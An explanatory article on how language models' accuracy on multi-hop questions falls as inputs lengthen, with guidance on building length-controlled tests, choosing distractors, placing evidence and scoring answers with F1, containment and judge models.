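# Measuring how language models lose accuracy on multi-hop questions as the context grows, and why it can collapse near 10,000 tokens

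## Multi-hop questions, long inputs and what a collapse means

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, tested the language model Qwen3-14B on questions that each required four linked facts. Its score fell from 0.98 out of 1 with 500-token inputs to 0.09 with 10,000-token inputs. The longer inputs filled less than a third of the model's context window, the most text it can process at once.

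A multi-hop question is one that a reader can answer only by combining several facts. Researchers use these questions to test whether a model can combine what it reads, since a model can often answer a question about a single sentence by matching words. Much practical work also requires combining facts, such as checking a claim against several documents or tracing a result through the scientific literature. The few relevant facts are usually surrounded by a lot of other text, so a model that does well on one page but badly on fifteen is of limited use for this work.

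### A three-hop question

Suppose someone asks: "In which town did the founder of the company that built the Tarrow Bridge grow up?" Every name in the question is fictitious, so no model can know the answer from its training. The text supplied with the question contains these three sentences, possibly pages apart and in any order:

1. Brask Engineering built the Tarrow Bridge.
2. Ilse Marrow founded Brask Engineering.
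3. Ilse Marrow grew up in Port Kelby.

A hop is one step from a known item to the next through one stated fact. The first hop leads from the bridge to Brask Engineering, the second from the company to Ilse Marrow, and the third from Marrow to Port Kelby, the answer. Brask Engineering and Ilse Marrow are intermediate answers, which the reader needs but the question doesn't mention. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, call an item of this kind a "bridge entity". In their example, the reader must identify Thom Yorke as the singer and songwriter of Radiohead before finding when he was born.

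The three sentences are the evidence. The context is all the text the model receives with the question, including the evidence. The rest of the context can be padding or similar distractors, and the difference matters a good deal when someone lengthens a test. Padding is text unrelated to the question, such as a paragraph on rainfall records. A similar distractor resembles the evidence or the question but doesn't give the answer, such as "Hollin and Sons built the Ashby Bridge" or "Peter Vance grew up in East Dunning". *Context Rot*, a July 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber from the retrieval-software company Chroma, makes the same distinction between distractors and irrelevant content. One of its questions asks for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one of its distractors gives the best writing tip from a college professor.

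Similar distractors make a test harder, but they also make shortcuts less likely to work. If Port Kelby were the only town in the context, a model could name it without looking at the bridge or the company. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) expresses the problem in algebra. If a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it succeeds by working through all *k* hops with probability at most *p* to the power *k*. A model that is right nine times in ten on single hops would therefore answer at most about 73% of three-hop questions and 66% of four-hop questions. A model that skips to the last hop and guesses from the type of answer succeeds with some probability *r*, which stays the same regardless of the number of hops. When *r* is high, the score is a poor measure of multi-hop reasoning.

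Papers count hops differently. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the notion "somewhat abstract" and say it covers a wide variety of tasks. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the separate texts a reader must consult, so the Tarrow Bridge question would have only two hops if the first two evidence sentences shared a paragraph. Trivedi and colleagues count reasoning steps and require each to depend on the answers to the steps before it. Some questions labelled multi-hop don't meet that requirement. For example, HotpotQA's "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" needs two facts, but neither helps a reader find the other. "Two-hop" scores from different papers may therefore describe tasks of different difficulty.

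### Tokens and the context window

A token is the unit of text a model reads. It can be a short word, a piece of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. In English, 10,000 tokens are roughly 7,500 words, or about 15 single-spaced pages. The 500-token inputs on which Qwen3-14B scored 0.98 would fill about three quarters of a page.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, including its own output. Sources give different figures for Qwen3-14B. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers' description of the model family, lists 128K tokens. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a paper on training models to use software tools, gives a native length of 32,768 tokens and an extended length of 131,072 with YaRN, a method for increasing the range of text positions a model can handle. The released configuration sets a limit of 40,960. A 10,000-token input is well within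 all of these limits, even with the 4,096 output tokens that Wan and colleagues allowed.

Exceeding the context window also produces a different failure from the four-hop collapse. When *Davinci-Tool* tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on long chains of tool use, the accumulated text exceeded the 40,960-token window and the runs produced no valid scores. In the four-hop experiment, the model processed the whole input and gave an answer, but it was usually wrong.

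Qwen3 was also trained on texts longer than 10,000 tokens. Most of its training used sequences of 4,096 tokens, but a final stage used sequences of 32,768, over hundreds of billions of tokens. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, three quarters of the text in that stage was between 16,384 and 32,768 tokens long, and the rest was between 4,096 and 16,384. Lack of training on inputs of this size is therefore an unlikely explanation for the collapse, although the long training texts may rarely have required four dependent steps.

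### How a model gets from the text to an answer

In a single pass, one call to the model must produce the whole answer. With direct prompting, the model reads the question and the context and immediately writes "Port Kelby". It has to identify Brask Engineering and Ilse Marrow without writing either name down. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model first writes out its reasoning, for example that Brask Engineering built the bridge, Ilse Marrow founded the company, and she grew up in Port Kelby.

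The written steps help the model answer because everything it has written so far becomes part of its input for the next token. Once the model has written "Ilse Marrow", the remaining task is close to a one-hop question about where Marrow grew up. In the four-hop experiment, Qwen3-14B scored 0.98 at 500 tokens with chain-of-thought and 0.26 with direct prompting, so written reasoning accounts for most of the starting score. Chain-of-thought does not shorten the context, so the model still has to find the right sentence about Marrow in the same 15 pages. If it gets the first hop wrong, every later step will be about the wrong person.

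The two ways of prompting are less distinct in recent models. Users can switch Qwen3 between a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a "non-thinking" mode for quick replies. A published score is hard to interpret without knowing both the mode and the prompt.

Within a pass, the model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. To produce each new token, it forms a weighted mix of information from the tokens that came before, and the weights sum to one:

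w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

A larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. Evenly spread weights would give each token 1/500 of the total in the short input and 1/10,000 in the long one. Trained models can instead put much of the weight on a few relevant words, so a longer input does not by itself mean that the evidence will be lost. But every added sentence competes with the evidence for weight, and a sentence about another founder of another company presumably competes more than one about rainfall.

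Some models also limit how far back attention reaches. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) contrasts Olmo3, which uses a sliding window in 24 of its 32 layers, with Qwen3, whose attention covers the entire context. So at 10,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B's attention could still reach every evidence sentence.

### Three public datasets

Most published work on multi-hop questions uses one or more of three datasets, all based on Wikipedia.

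HotpotQA has about 113,000 two-hop questions, which crowd workers wrote after reading pairs of linked or comparable paragraphs. In the usual setting, each question comes with its two evidence paragraphs and eight distractors found by searching for text that resembles the question.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions made by filling templates with facts from Wikipedia and the Wikidata database. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, of which eight are distractors if the question has two hops and six if it has four.

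Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue, a dataset of about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, by chaining single-hop questions. They discarded links that a model could answer without the previous step. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors chosen to be hard to distinguish from the evidence.

These datasets are still in use. *ConRAG* (2026), which proposes a lightweight method for multi-hop questions, relies on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. But they were not made to study length. MuSiQue excludes source paragraphs of more than 300 words, so the 20 paragraphs it supplies with each question cannot exceed 6,000 words, or about 8,000 tokens. The other two datasets supply only 10 paragraphs per question. Measuring accuracy up to 10,000 tokens therefore requires adding text and deciding what text to add. Questions with long chains are also scarce. Only 405 of the 2,417 answerable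 questions in MuSiQue's development set have four hops.

### Context rot, decline and collapse

The popular name for the loss of quality in long inputs is "context rot". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, recorded its first use on 18 June 2025, by the Hacker News commenter Workaccount2. The commenter described long working sessions that fill up with distractions and dead ends, and said that with Gemini 2.5 the rot shows at around 100,000 tokens even when the context is good.

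The Chroma report spread the term "context rot" a month later and gave it a broader sense. Hong and colleagues tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying a long run of the word "apple" with a single "apples" in it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, uses the term more narrowly, for a declining ability to recall information from the context. In all three uses the term describes an observation, so it can't explain what caused a result. Hong and colleagues say that they do not explain the mechanism.

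The term also covers curves of different shapes. Anthropic describes "a performance gradient rather than a hard cliff", while Wan and colleagues call their result an "accuracy cliff". These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic is generalising over many uses, while the cliff appears on questions that chain several hops. On one-hop questions with chain-of-thought, Qwen3-14B's score fell gradually, from 1.00 at 500 tokens to 0.96 at 10,000.

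The fall from 0.98 to 0.09 on four-hop questions is a collapse, meaning a drop from a high score to near zero over a short range of lengths. The term does not imply a threshold at which some mechanism fails. Compounding of small errors does not obviously explain the drop. Four independent hops at 0.96 each would give about 0.85, although this comparison is rough because the four-hop inputs also contained more similar distractors.

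With direct prompting, the score on the same four-hop questions falls from 0.26 at 500 tokens to 0.00 at 10,000. This is the largest relative loss, but the model was already failing most of the questions at 500 tokens, so the added length can explain a drop of only 0.26. A long-input score therefore means little without the evidence-only baseline, which is the score when the model receives only the evidence.

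### What a measured drop leaves open

A score can fall even when the model understands the text as well as before. If longer inputs lead a model to answer "She grew up in Port Kelby" instead of "Port Kelby", a metric that compares words will give it a lower score for the four extra words. A model may also reach its output limit before it gives an answer. The high starting score may also be misleading if the model learned the answers in training or could guess them. A no-context baseline, which is the score when the model gets only the question, checks for this.

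Even if the drop is real, its cause can be hard to identify, because adding text usually changes several things at once. *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) tested two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on HotpotQA questions. When the models were given every paragraph supplied with a question instead of only the evidence sentences, F1, a score for word overlap with the correct answer, fell by 17 to 21 points. The added paragraphs made the input longer but also brought in competing names and facts, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A model may also have failed to find a fact, or found the facts and failed to combine them. Position may matter too. In the "lost in the middle" result of 2023, models made poorer use of facts in the middle of a long input than of facts near its ends.

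Wan and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, but that is a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-14B, with much the same design and training. Qwen3-14B dates from the spring of 2025, and the largest model in the family has 235 billion parameters. A newer or larger model might show the same drop at longer inputs, or a more gradual one, so its score at 10,000 tokens has to be measured.

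## Building a test that varies length and number of hops

A simple test could add text to a set of multi-hop questions and plot the score against length. The score would probably fall, but the plot would be hard to interpret if half of the questions never needed several hops, or if the added text introduced new wrong answers as well as more tokens. A test builder can avoid most of these problems by deciding, in order, which questions to ask, how to add length, how to vary the number of hops, and where to put the evidence.

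### Step 1: choosing the questions

A question that looks multi-hop can have a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without making one of the hops. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, catalogued the shortcuts in HotpotQA. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a reserve in the Congo protects. The intended route goes from the reserve to the bonobo, then to its old name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to it and ignore the reserve. Another question describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as an industrialist and the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so a single sentence naming him is enough to answer the question.

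Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions from HotpotQA by hand and found that only 27 needed more than one hop. Another 35 had a shortcut because the distractors were weak, 26 contained redundant clues like those about Kaiser, and 8 were plain one-hop questions. The other 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. Graduate students could use the shortcuts too. Those who saw only one of the two evidence paragraphs, together with the distractors, reached an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.87 for those who saw all the paragraphs.

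The 35 questions with weak distractors are a particular problem for a length test, because added text can remove their shortcut. Once the context contains a second paragraph about an animal, the bonobo question actually needs two hops. The score may then drop because the question has become harder, but on the plot the drop will look like an effect of length.

A third shortcut is answering from memory. Barati and colleagues tested two Llama models on HotpotQA questions with no accompanying text. The smaller model reached an F1 of 0.30 and the larger 0.42. Some of that is luck on yes-or-no questions, but when a model can answer from memory, a correct answer doesn't show whether it used the text.

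#### How MuSiQue composes its questions

Trivedi and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by building multi-hop questions out of simple ones. One of their three-hop questions asks what currency people use where Billy Giles died. It joins three simple questions: where Giles died (Belfast), which part of the United Kingdom Belfast is in (Northern Ireland), and what the currency of Northern Ireland is (the pound sterling). They could join two simple questions if the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second.

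Each candidate pair then had to pass two filters, which used language models of the time, trained for the purpose:

1. The models tried to answer the first question without any text. If their answers overlapped with the correct one at an average F1 of 0.5 or more, the pair was out.
2. The models tried to answer the second question with the linking name blanked out, as in "What is the unit of currency in ___?", given the evidence paragraph and nine distractors. If they could usually still find the answer, the pair was out.

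Only 26.5% of the second questions were kept. Trivedi and colleagues chained the remaining pairs into questions of two to four hops, and crowd workers wrote each chain as a single question. The training and test questions share no component questions, component answers or evidence paragraphs.

A model that could read only one paragraph scored 0.32 on MuSiQue, but would have scored 0.59 without the filters. It scored 0.65 on HotpotQA and 0.60 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

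#### What the REALHOP audit found

A filter built on the models of 2021 may not stop a model of 2026, which has memorized far more of Wikipedia. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, tested this directly. They took questions that a model answered correctly with the full context, deleted one piece of evidence at a time, and asked again. If the answer depends on every hop, each deletion should break it. Their measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate, is an average over the questions that the model first answered correctly:

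rate = average of (deletions that break the answer ÷ deletions tried)

If a model still answers a four-hop question correctly after three of its four deletions, that question contributes a failure rate of 25%. Averaged over DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, the failure rate was 27.4% on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA. Even on MuSiQue, the models still answered correctly after almost three quarters of the deletions. Deleting a similar amount of background text barely changed accuracy on MuSiQue (87.3%, compared with 87.4% for the full text), so the failures came from losing the evidence and not from the deletion itself.

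Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced the names with invented ones and split some facts across two sentences that the model must combine. For each hop, they also added a competing path, which starts with a near-miss fact that fails the question's requirement and continues with the facts needed to reach a wrong answer. The rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the three models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly with the full context. In a smaller comparison on 73 questions, renaming and rewriting the evidence raised the rate from 23% to 58%, and adding the competing paths raised it to 91%, so invented names are not enough on their own. About two thirds of the wrong answers on the rebuilt questions were the ones the competing paths were designed to reach.

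The rate describes how a model behaves under deletion, not how it reached its answer internally. It also varies by model, so a builder should repeat the deletions with each model under test. It is also worth reading the questions for defects. In a sample of 80 MuSiQue questions, Tao and colleagues checked only those that almost every model had missed, and found seven with defects. One asks which county borders Bancroft's county, but several counties do.

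#### What the two baselines rule out

The no-context baseline exposes memory and guessing, and it also sets a rough floor for the length curve. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *RULER*, a benchmark for long inputs, that Yi-34B's question-answering score approached its no-context baseline as they added paragraphs. Some of its wrong answers matched those it gave without any text. A model that no longer uses the context can therefore still score well above zero on real-world questions.

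Ignoring the no-context floor can make a loss look smaller than it is. The two Llama models lost 17 to 21 points when they received every paragraph, but kept roughly three quarters of their evidence-only scores. Subtracting the no-context scores (0.30 for the smaller model and 0.42 for the larger) shows that the smaller model kept 61% of what the evidence had added and the larger one only 44%.

The evidence-only baseline shows whether the model can answer the question when the context contains no irrelevant text. A low score suggests that the question is badly worded, the reference answer is wrong or the model can't follow the chain, so the test can't show how length affects accuracy.

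Neither baseline detects the answer-type shortcut. Port Kelby is the only town in the three Tarrow Bridge sentences, so even a model that ignores the chain will get a perfect evidence-only score, and the first distractor that mentions another town may lower that score. A third baseline, made up of the evidence and a fixed set of similar distractors with no padding, solves this. It is a better starting point for a length curve because the distractors have already removed the shortcut.

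### Step 2: adding length

Whatever the method, the builder should ask the same questions at every length, so that results on each question can be compared across lengths. The added text can come from four sources, and each changes something besides the number of tokens.

**Irrelevant padding** comes closest to changing only the length, because it adds no plausible wrong answers. In some of their retrieval tests, Hsieh and colleagues pad the context with a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. In others they use essays by Paul Graham. The evidence may stand out from the padding, as a sentence about who founded an engineering firm does among remarks on grass, so the test may understate the loss of accuracy on ordinary documents. Varied prose in the same style as the evidence is safer, provided it contains no names of the same type as the answer.

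**Similar distractors** are closer to real inputs, where a search for one bridge returns pages on other bridges, but they also make the number of wrong candidates grow with length. Wan and colleagues used them to lengthen their inputs. The choice of distractor can affect how much accuracy falls. Trivedi and colleagues trained and tested a model on versions of MuSiQue with 10 and with 20 paragraphs per question. When the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, doubling the paragraphs lowered F1 from 0.57 to 0.50. When they came from the evidence paragraphs of other questions, which look much more like real evidence, F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.42.

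Similar distractors can also create a second correct answer by accident, for example by naming another builder of the Tarrow Bridge, so someone has to check them. They may also be hard for only one model. Min and colleagues chose new distractors to fool one small model, and its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 0.67 to 0.47. Retraining the model on the same kind of distractors raised its F1 to 0.60.

**Further retrieved documents** come from a search engine. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), another long-input benchmark, calculates how many 100-word Wikipedia passages fit into the chosen length. For a HotpotQA question, it includes the two evidence passages and fills the remaining places with the highest-ranked passages that do not contain the answer. Many products feed documents to a model in a similar way. However, search results become less relevant further down the list. An input of 8,000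 tokens holds roughly 60 such passages, and the sixtieth is usually much less like the question than the third. The extra text in a long input is therefore less distracting than the text in a short one, which may flatten the accuracy curve.

**Naturally long texts**, such as novels and legal files, have realistic structure, with facts that recur and people who go by several names, but they are the hardest to control. Yen and colleagues shorten a long document by cutting text from the end, which can remove the evidence needed to answer a question. Some questions may then be answerable only at the longer length, so the score can rise as the input grows. Using a different document for each length avoids the cut but changes the questions. With famous books, a model may also answer from memory, which some benchmarks reduce by renaming the main characters.

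Tao and colleagues built a set of 216 questions from two of these sources by placing invented evidence chains and competing paths inside real long documents. The inputs run from about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. Average accuracy across 16 models ranged from 26% for Kimi K2.6 to 83% for Claude Opus 5, so the set separates models well. It does not produce a curve of accuracy against length, because each question exists at only one length.

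| Source of added text | What else changes as the input grows | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant padding | Evidence may stand out more by topic and style | Isolating length |
| Similar distractors | More wrong candidates; more risk of a second correct answer | Measuring resistance to confusion |
| Retrieved documents | Average similarity to the question falls | Imitating a search product |
| Naturally long texts | Evidence may drop out of short versions, or the questions differ | Checking realism |

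#### An existing dataset at set lengths

RULER shows how to extend a short-input dataset to long inputs. For its HotpotQA task, Hsieh and colleagues insert a question's evidence paragraphs among random paragraphs from the same dataset, adding more random paragraphs until the input reaches the target length. They generate 500 examples at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Random paragraphs from HotpotQA fall between padding and similar distractors. They share the encyclopedic style of the evidence, so the evidence does not stand out, but few of them are closely related to the question. Some will happen to contain a name of the right type, and a longer input will include more of these paragraphs. The answer-type shortcut therefore becomes less reliable, and a question like the one about the bonobo can become harder.

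The task also starts at 4,000 tokens, eight times the shortest input in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, so it cannot detect any loss at shorter lengths. Hsieh and colleagues warn that good results at 4,000 tokens do not necessarily mean perfect ability at that length. They also do not control where the evidence falls in the input, and they report only one score per length.

Context lengths are also reported in different units. For *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard, Mai and Attia ran the same task at a setting of 128K but counted length in words, by splitting the text at spaces. For a typical model, 128,000 English words are around 170,000 tokens. Yen and colleagues use K to mean 1,024, so their 8K is 8,192 tokens. These differences matter little when accuracy declines gradually, but they could change the length at which it appears to collapse. A test builder should count tokens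 with the tokenizer of the model under test and publish the actual counts.

### Step 3: varying the number of hops

Comparing existing two-hop and four-hop questions rarely isolates the effect of the number of hops. When Barati and colleagues gave the larger Llama model only the evidence sentences, it scored 0.80 on HotpotQA questions with two supporting facts, 0.79 on those with three and 0.83 on those with four or more. Adding facts does not make a question easier, but the groups also differed in question type and in the form of the answer. The form matters because a guess at a yes-or-no answer is right half the time, while a guess at a date is almost never right. Barati and colleagues caution against treating the number of facts as a measure of reasoning depth.

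Questions with different numbers of hops can have the same total number of distractors or the same number per hop, but not both. MuSiQue gives each question 20 paragraphs, so a two-hop question has 18 distractors and a four-hop question has 16. These totals are close, but the two-hop question has nine distractors per hop and the four-hop question has four.

Nested questions avoid most of these problems. The builder writes one context and asks several questions about it, each starting further back in the same chain:

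- One hop: In which town did Ilse Marrow grow up?
- Two hops: In which town did the founder of Brask Engineering grow up?
- Three hops: In which town did the founder of the company that built the Tarrow Bridge grow up?

A sentence stating that the painting *Grey Morning* shows the Tarrow Bridge would supply a fourth hop. All four questions have the same answer and the same context, word for word, so answer type, length and the total number of distractors are equal. The remaining difference, which is inherent in adding hops, is that a longer chain has more places where a near-miss can mislead the model. Trivedi and colleagues removed most such nested questions from MuSiQue to keep it varied, but the dataset includes the component questions for each item, so a test builder can restore the shorter versions.

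The shape of the chain should match too. MuSiQue has six shapes, some of which branch. One three-hop question asks when the first branch of the business behind the word "McDonaldization" opened in the country where Horndean is located. A reader can identify McDonald's and England in either order, and only the last step needs both. The Tarrow Bridge question also has three hops, but each one after the first needs the previous answer. Treating the two questions as equally deep would make the effect of adding a hop harder to measure.

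If a system's score does not change with the number of hops, it may be skipping some of them. On MuSiQue, the best system that Trivedi and colleagues built answered the component questions one by one, and its F1 fell from 0.58 on two hops to 0.48 on three and 0.28 on four. Another system answered directly from the whole context and scored about 0.42 at every hop count, as we would expect if it were guessing at the last hop without working through the earlier ones.

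### Step 4: placing the evidence

Placement covers the order of the facts, the spacing between them, and their depth, meaning how far into the context they lie. Any of these can change the score at a fixed length, and in a careless design they change along with length or the number of hops. Wan and colleagues used one fixed order and even spacing for each hop count, so their two-hop and four-hop questions also differ in order and spacing.

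Three facts can appear in six orders, and four facts in 24. A reader can follow the chain from beginning to end if the sentence about the bridge comes first, but if the sentence about Port Kelby comes first, the reader meets the answer before knowing that Ilse Marrow matters. The question's position before or after the text also affects how easily the reader can follow the chain, so it should stay the same throughout the test.

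The builder can randomize placement or cross it with the other variables. Randomizing means drawing a new order and new depths for each question. This takes little compute and stops any single placement from dominating the average, but it reveals little about which placements are hard. Crossing means running every question in every chosen placement, which gives a separate score for each placement but takes several times as many runs. Yen and colleagues use both methods. They place a single evidence passage at six evenly spaced depths, but use only three random shuffles for HotpotQA, where there are two evidence passages. With 300 three-hop questions, a good compromise is to give each of the six orders to 50 questions and keep that assignment at every length. This balances the average and allows a rough comparison between orders without extra runs.

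When the input gets longer, the facts can't keep both the same relative positions and the same distance from each other. If three facts lie at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through, they are 250 tokens apart in a 1,000-token input and 2,000 tokens apart in an 8,000-token input. Keeping them 250 tokens apart would bunch them together in one part of the longer input. Tests usually keep the relative positions constant and accept the wider gaps. An extra run with the three facts side by side in the long input then indicates how much of the accuracy loss is due to the gaps.

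### The running example at 1,000 and 8,000 tokens

The Tarrow Bridge question and a short instruction take about 40 tokens, and the three evidence sentences about 30. Next come twelve distractor sentences of about 10 tokens each. Six of them are near-misses, and they cover every hop:

- Lunt and Hare repainted the Tarrow Bridge. Otto Finch founded Lunt and Hare. Otto Finch grew up in Fenmouth.
- Oda Strand managed Brask Engineering. Oda Strand grew up in Corrin Dale.
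- Ilse Marrow retired to Sorrel Bay.

The other six form two complete chains about other bridges, such as the Ashby Bridge, built by a company whose founder grew up in East Dunning. The context now names six towns, so a model that picks one at random will be right one time in six. Padding fills the remaining space.

| Ingredient (tokens) | 1,000 | 8,000, more padding | 8,000, more distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
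| Instruction and question | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Evidence | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Similar distractors | 120 | 120 | 960 |
| Padding | 810 | 7,810 | 6,970 |
| Towns named | 6 | 6 | 34 |

Using two long versions separates the effect of length from the effect of distractors. The second column differs from the first only in length, while the third keeps that length and changes the distractors. With only the first and third columns, the measured drop in accuracy might well be larger, but you could not tell how much of it each change caused.

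The 84 extra distractor sentences in the third column have to form chains about other bridges, because a text that named too many managers of Brask Engineering would stop making sense. The added distractors are therefore less misleading on average than the original twelve, and the third column probably underestimates how much a large number of near-misses would reduce accuracy.

### The full grid

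Every context now includes the *Grey Morning* sentence in place of ten tokens of padding, and the nested questions cover one to four hops. The grid below shows the number of model calls in each cell for 300 chains, each with its own invented names.

| Input | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Evidence only | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
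| Evidence and twelve distractors, no padding | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 1,000 tokens | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 1,000 tokens, one evidence sentence deleted | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 2,000 tokens, both long versions | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 4,000 tokens, both long versions | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 8,000 tokens, both long versions | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The total is 15,000 calls per model and prompt. Every cell at 1,000 tokens or more should use the same chains, assignment of evidence orders and question position. The number of distractors should change only between the two long versions. The builder should record the actual token count of each input and whether the model finished its answer before reaching the output limit. If each piece of evidence is a paragraph instead of a sentence, the deletion row needs a second row for comparison, with an equal amount of padding removed.

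With 300 questions in a cell, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. That is easily precise enough to detect a collapse, but detecting a gradual decline of two or three points per doubling of length would take more questions.

It makes sense to run the first four rows before the rest. If the model answers many questions correctly from the question alone, the invented names are leaking information and the chains need repair. If the four-hop score is low even without padding, longer four-hop inputs can't show much about the effect of length, so the builder can skip those calls or try a stronger prompt first.

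## Scoring the answers with F1 and its alternatives

A full run of the grid yields 15,000 outputs for one model and prompt, and the tester has to score each one. The scoring rule affects the shape of the length curve as well as its height, and can create a false drop or hide a real one.

### From output to score

The tester first has to extract the answer from the output, because a chain-of-thought output may run to hundreds of words and only the last few are the answer. A common solution is to have the model put a fixed marker before its answer. *BOS Summary* (2026), for example, takes the text after "Answer:". Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used three extraction rules to score the same Qwen3-8B outputs on 1,319 school maths problems. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%, depending on the rule.

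Most scorers then normalize the model's answer and the reference answer. They convert both to lower case, drop punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapse repeated spaces. Exact match is 1 if the two normalized texts are identical and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, using two fractions:

precision P = shared words ÷ words in the model's answer

recall R = shared words ÷ words in the reference

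F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 0 when the two texts share no words. Exact match and F1 became familiar through *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset with several reference answers per question, where the scorer keeps the best match. Even people don't reach 100%. One person's answers, scored against those of others, got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

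Containment match is 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the model's output, usually ignoring case. The last option is a judge model, a second language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer as input and labels the answer right or wrong.

Suppose the reference is "William Jefferson Clinton". The last column gives the verdict that a reliable judge should reach.

| Model's answer | P | R | F1 | Exact match | Containment | Judge |
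|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Jefferson Clinton | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | right |
| Bill Clinton | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | right |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | wrong |
| The president at the time was William Jefferson Clinton. | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | right |
| Either William Jefferson Clinton or George Bush | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | wrong |

"Hillary Clinton" gets the same F1 as "Bill Clinton" because each shares one word with the reference. The correct sentence has seven words after the scorer removes both uses of "the", and three of them match the reference. The answer that names two presidents also has seven words and three matches, so it gets the same F1. An average F1 of 0.4 could therefore mean that 40% of the answers are perfect and the rest score zero, or that every answer shares one word with its reference and none is right.

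In a test with invented names, the builder can prevent most of this partial credit by choosing town names that share no words, so that a wrong town scores 0. If the context names both Port Kelby and Port Alder, answering with one instead of the other scores 0.5.

Containment has its own false positives, such as matching the reference "3" to the answer "1993". If the scorer searches the whole chain of thought instead of just the final answer, a model also gets credit for a correct answer that it mentioned but didn't give as its final answer.

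### Comparing the metrics with human judgment

In *The First Drop of Ink*, a study of distracting documents, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) checked how often containment fails. On HotpotQA, it marked 36 of 200 answers wrong that were right in meaning, which lowers measured accuracy by 18 percentage points. The mismatches they list include "three" for "3" and "Bill Clinton" for "William Jefferson Clinton". They switched to GPT-4o-mini as a judge and checked 100 of its verdicts on each of four datasets by hand. It had rejected a correct answer in 17 of the 400 cases, about 4%. Both counts cover only correct answers marked wrong. A check of the scoring in a length test should also count wrong answers marked right, since a lenient judge could hide a decline in accuracy.

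Exact match and F1 do worse when models answer in sentences. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,288 answers from eight models that had reasoned before answering. The correlation with the human labels was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 (counting 0.5 or more as right) and 0.85 for the best model judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% by exact match, 26.1% by F1 and 89.0% from a Llama judge, and almost all of that gap comes from how the answers were worded.

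The best judge's scores correlated with human judgments at 0.90 for numbers but only 0.35 for occupations. For one question with the reference answer "actor", it accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the human labeller had rejected.

Word overlap can also hide a collapse. Yen and colleagues tested models from 2024 on summaries of long documents, comparing ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score common for summaries, with a GPT-4o judge that checked each summary claim by claim. On one dataset, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters fell from 11.0 to 0.2 on the judge's scale between 32K and 128K tokens, while its ROUGE-L score fell only from 15.0 to 11.9. ROUGE-L can also miss an improvement. When GPT-4o wrote the summaries, its judge score rose from 13.6 to 32.9 between 8K and 128K, as it received more of each document, but its ROUGE-L score rose by only about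 one point. Summaries in the same style share many ordinary words, even when they contain errors. Yen and colleagues therefore used judges for summaries and for one set of open-ended questions, but kept containment for HotpotQA, where answers are short.

How well a judge agrees with people needs careful reporting in a length test. If 90% of the answers at the longest input are wrong, a judge that rejects everything will agree with a human 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

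kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

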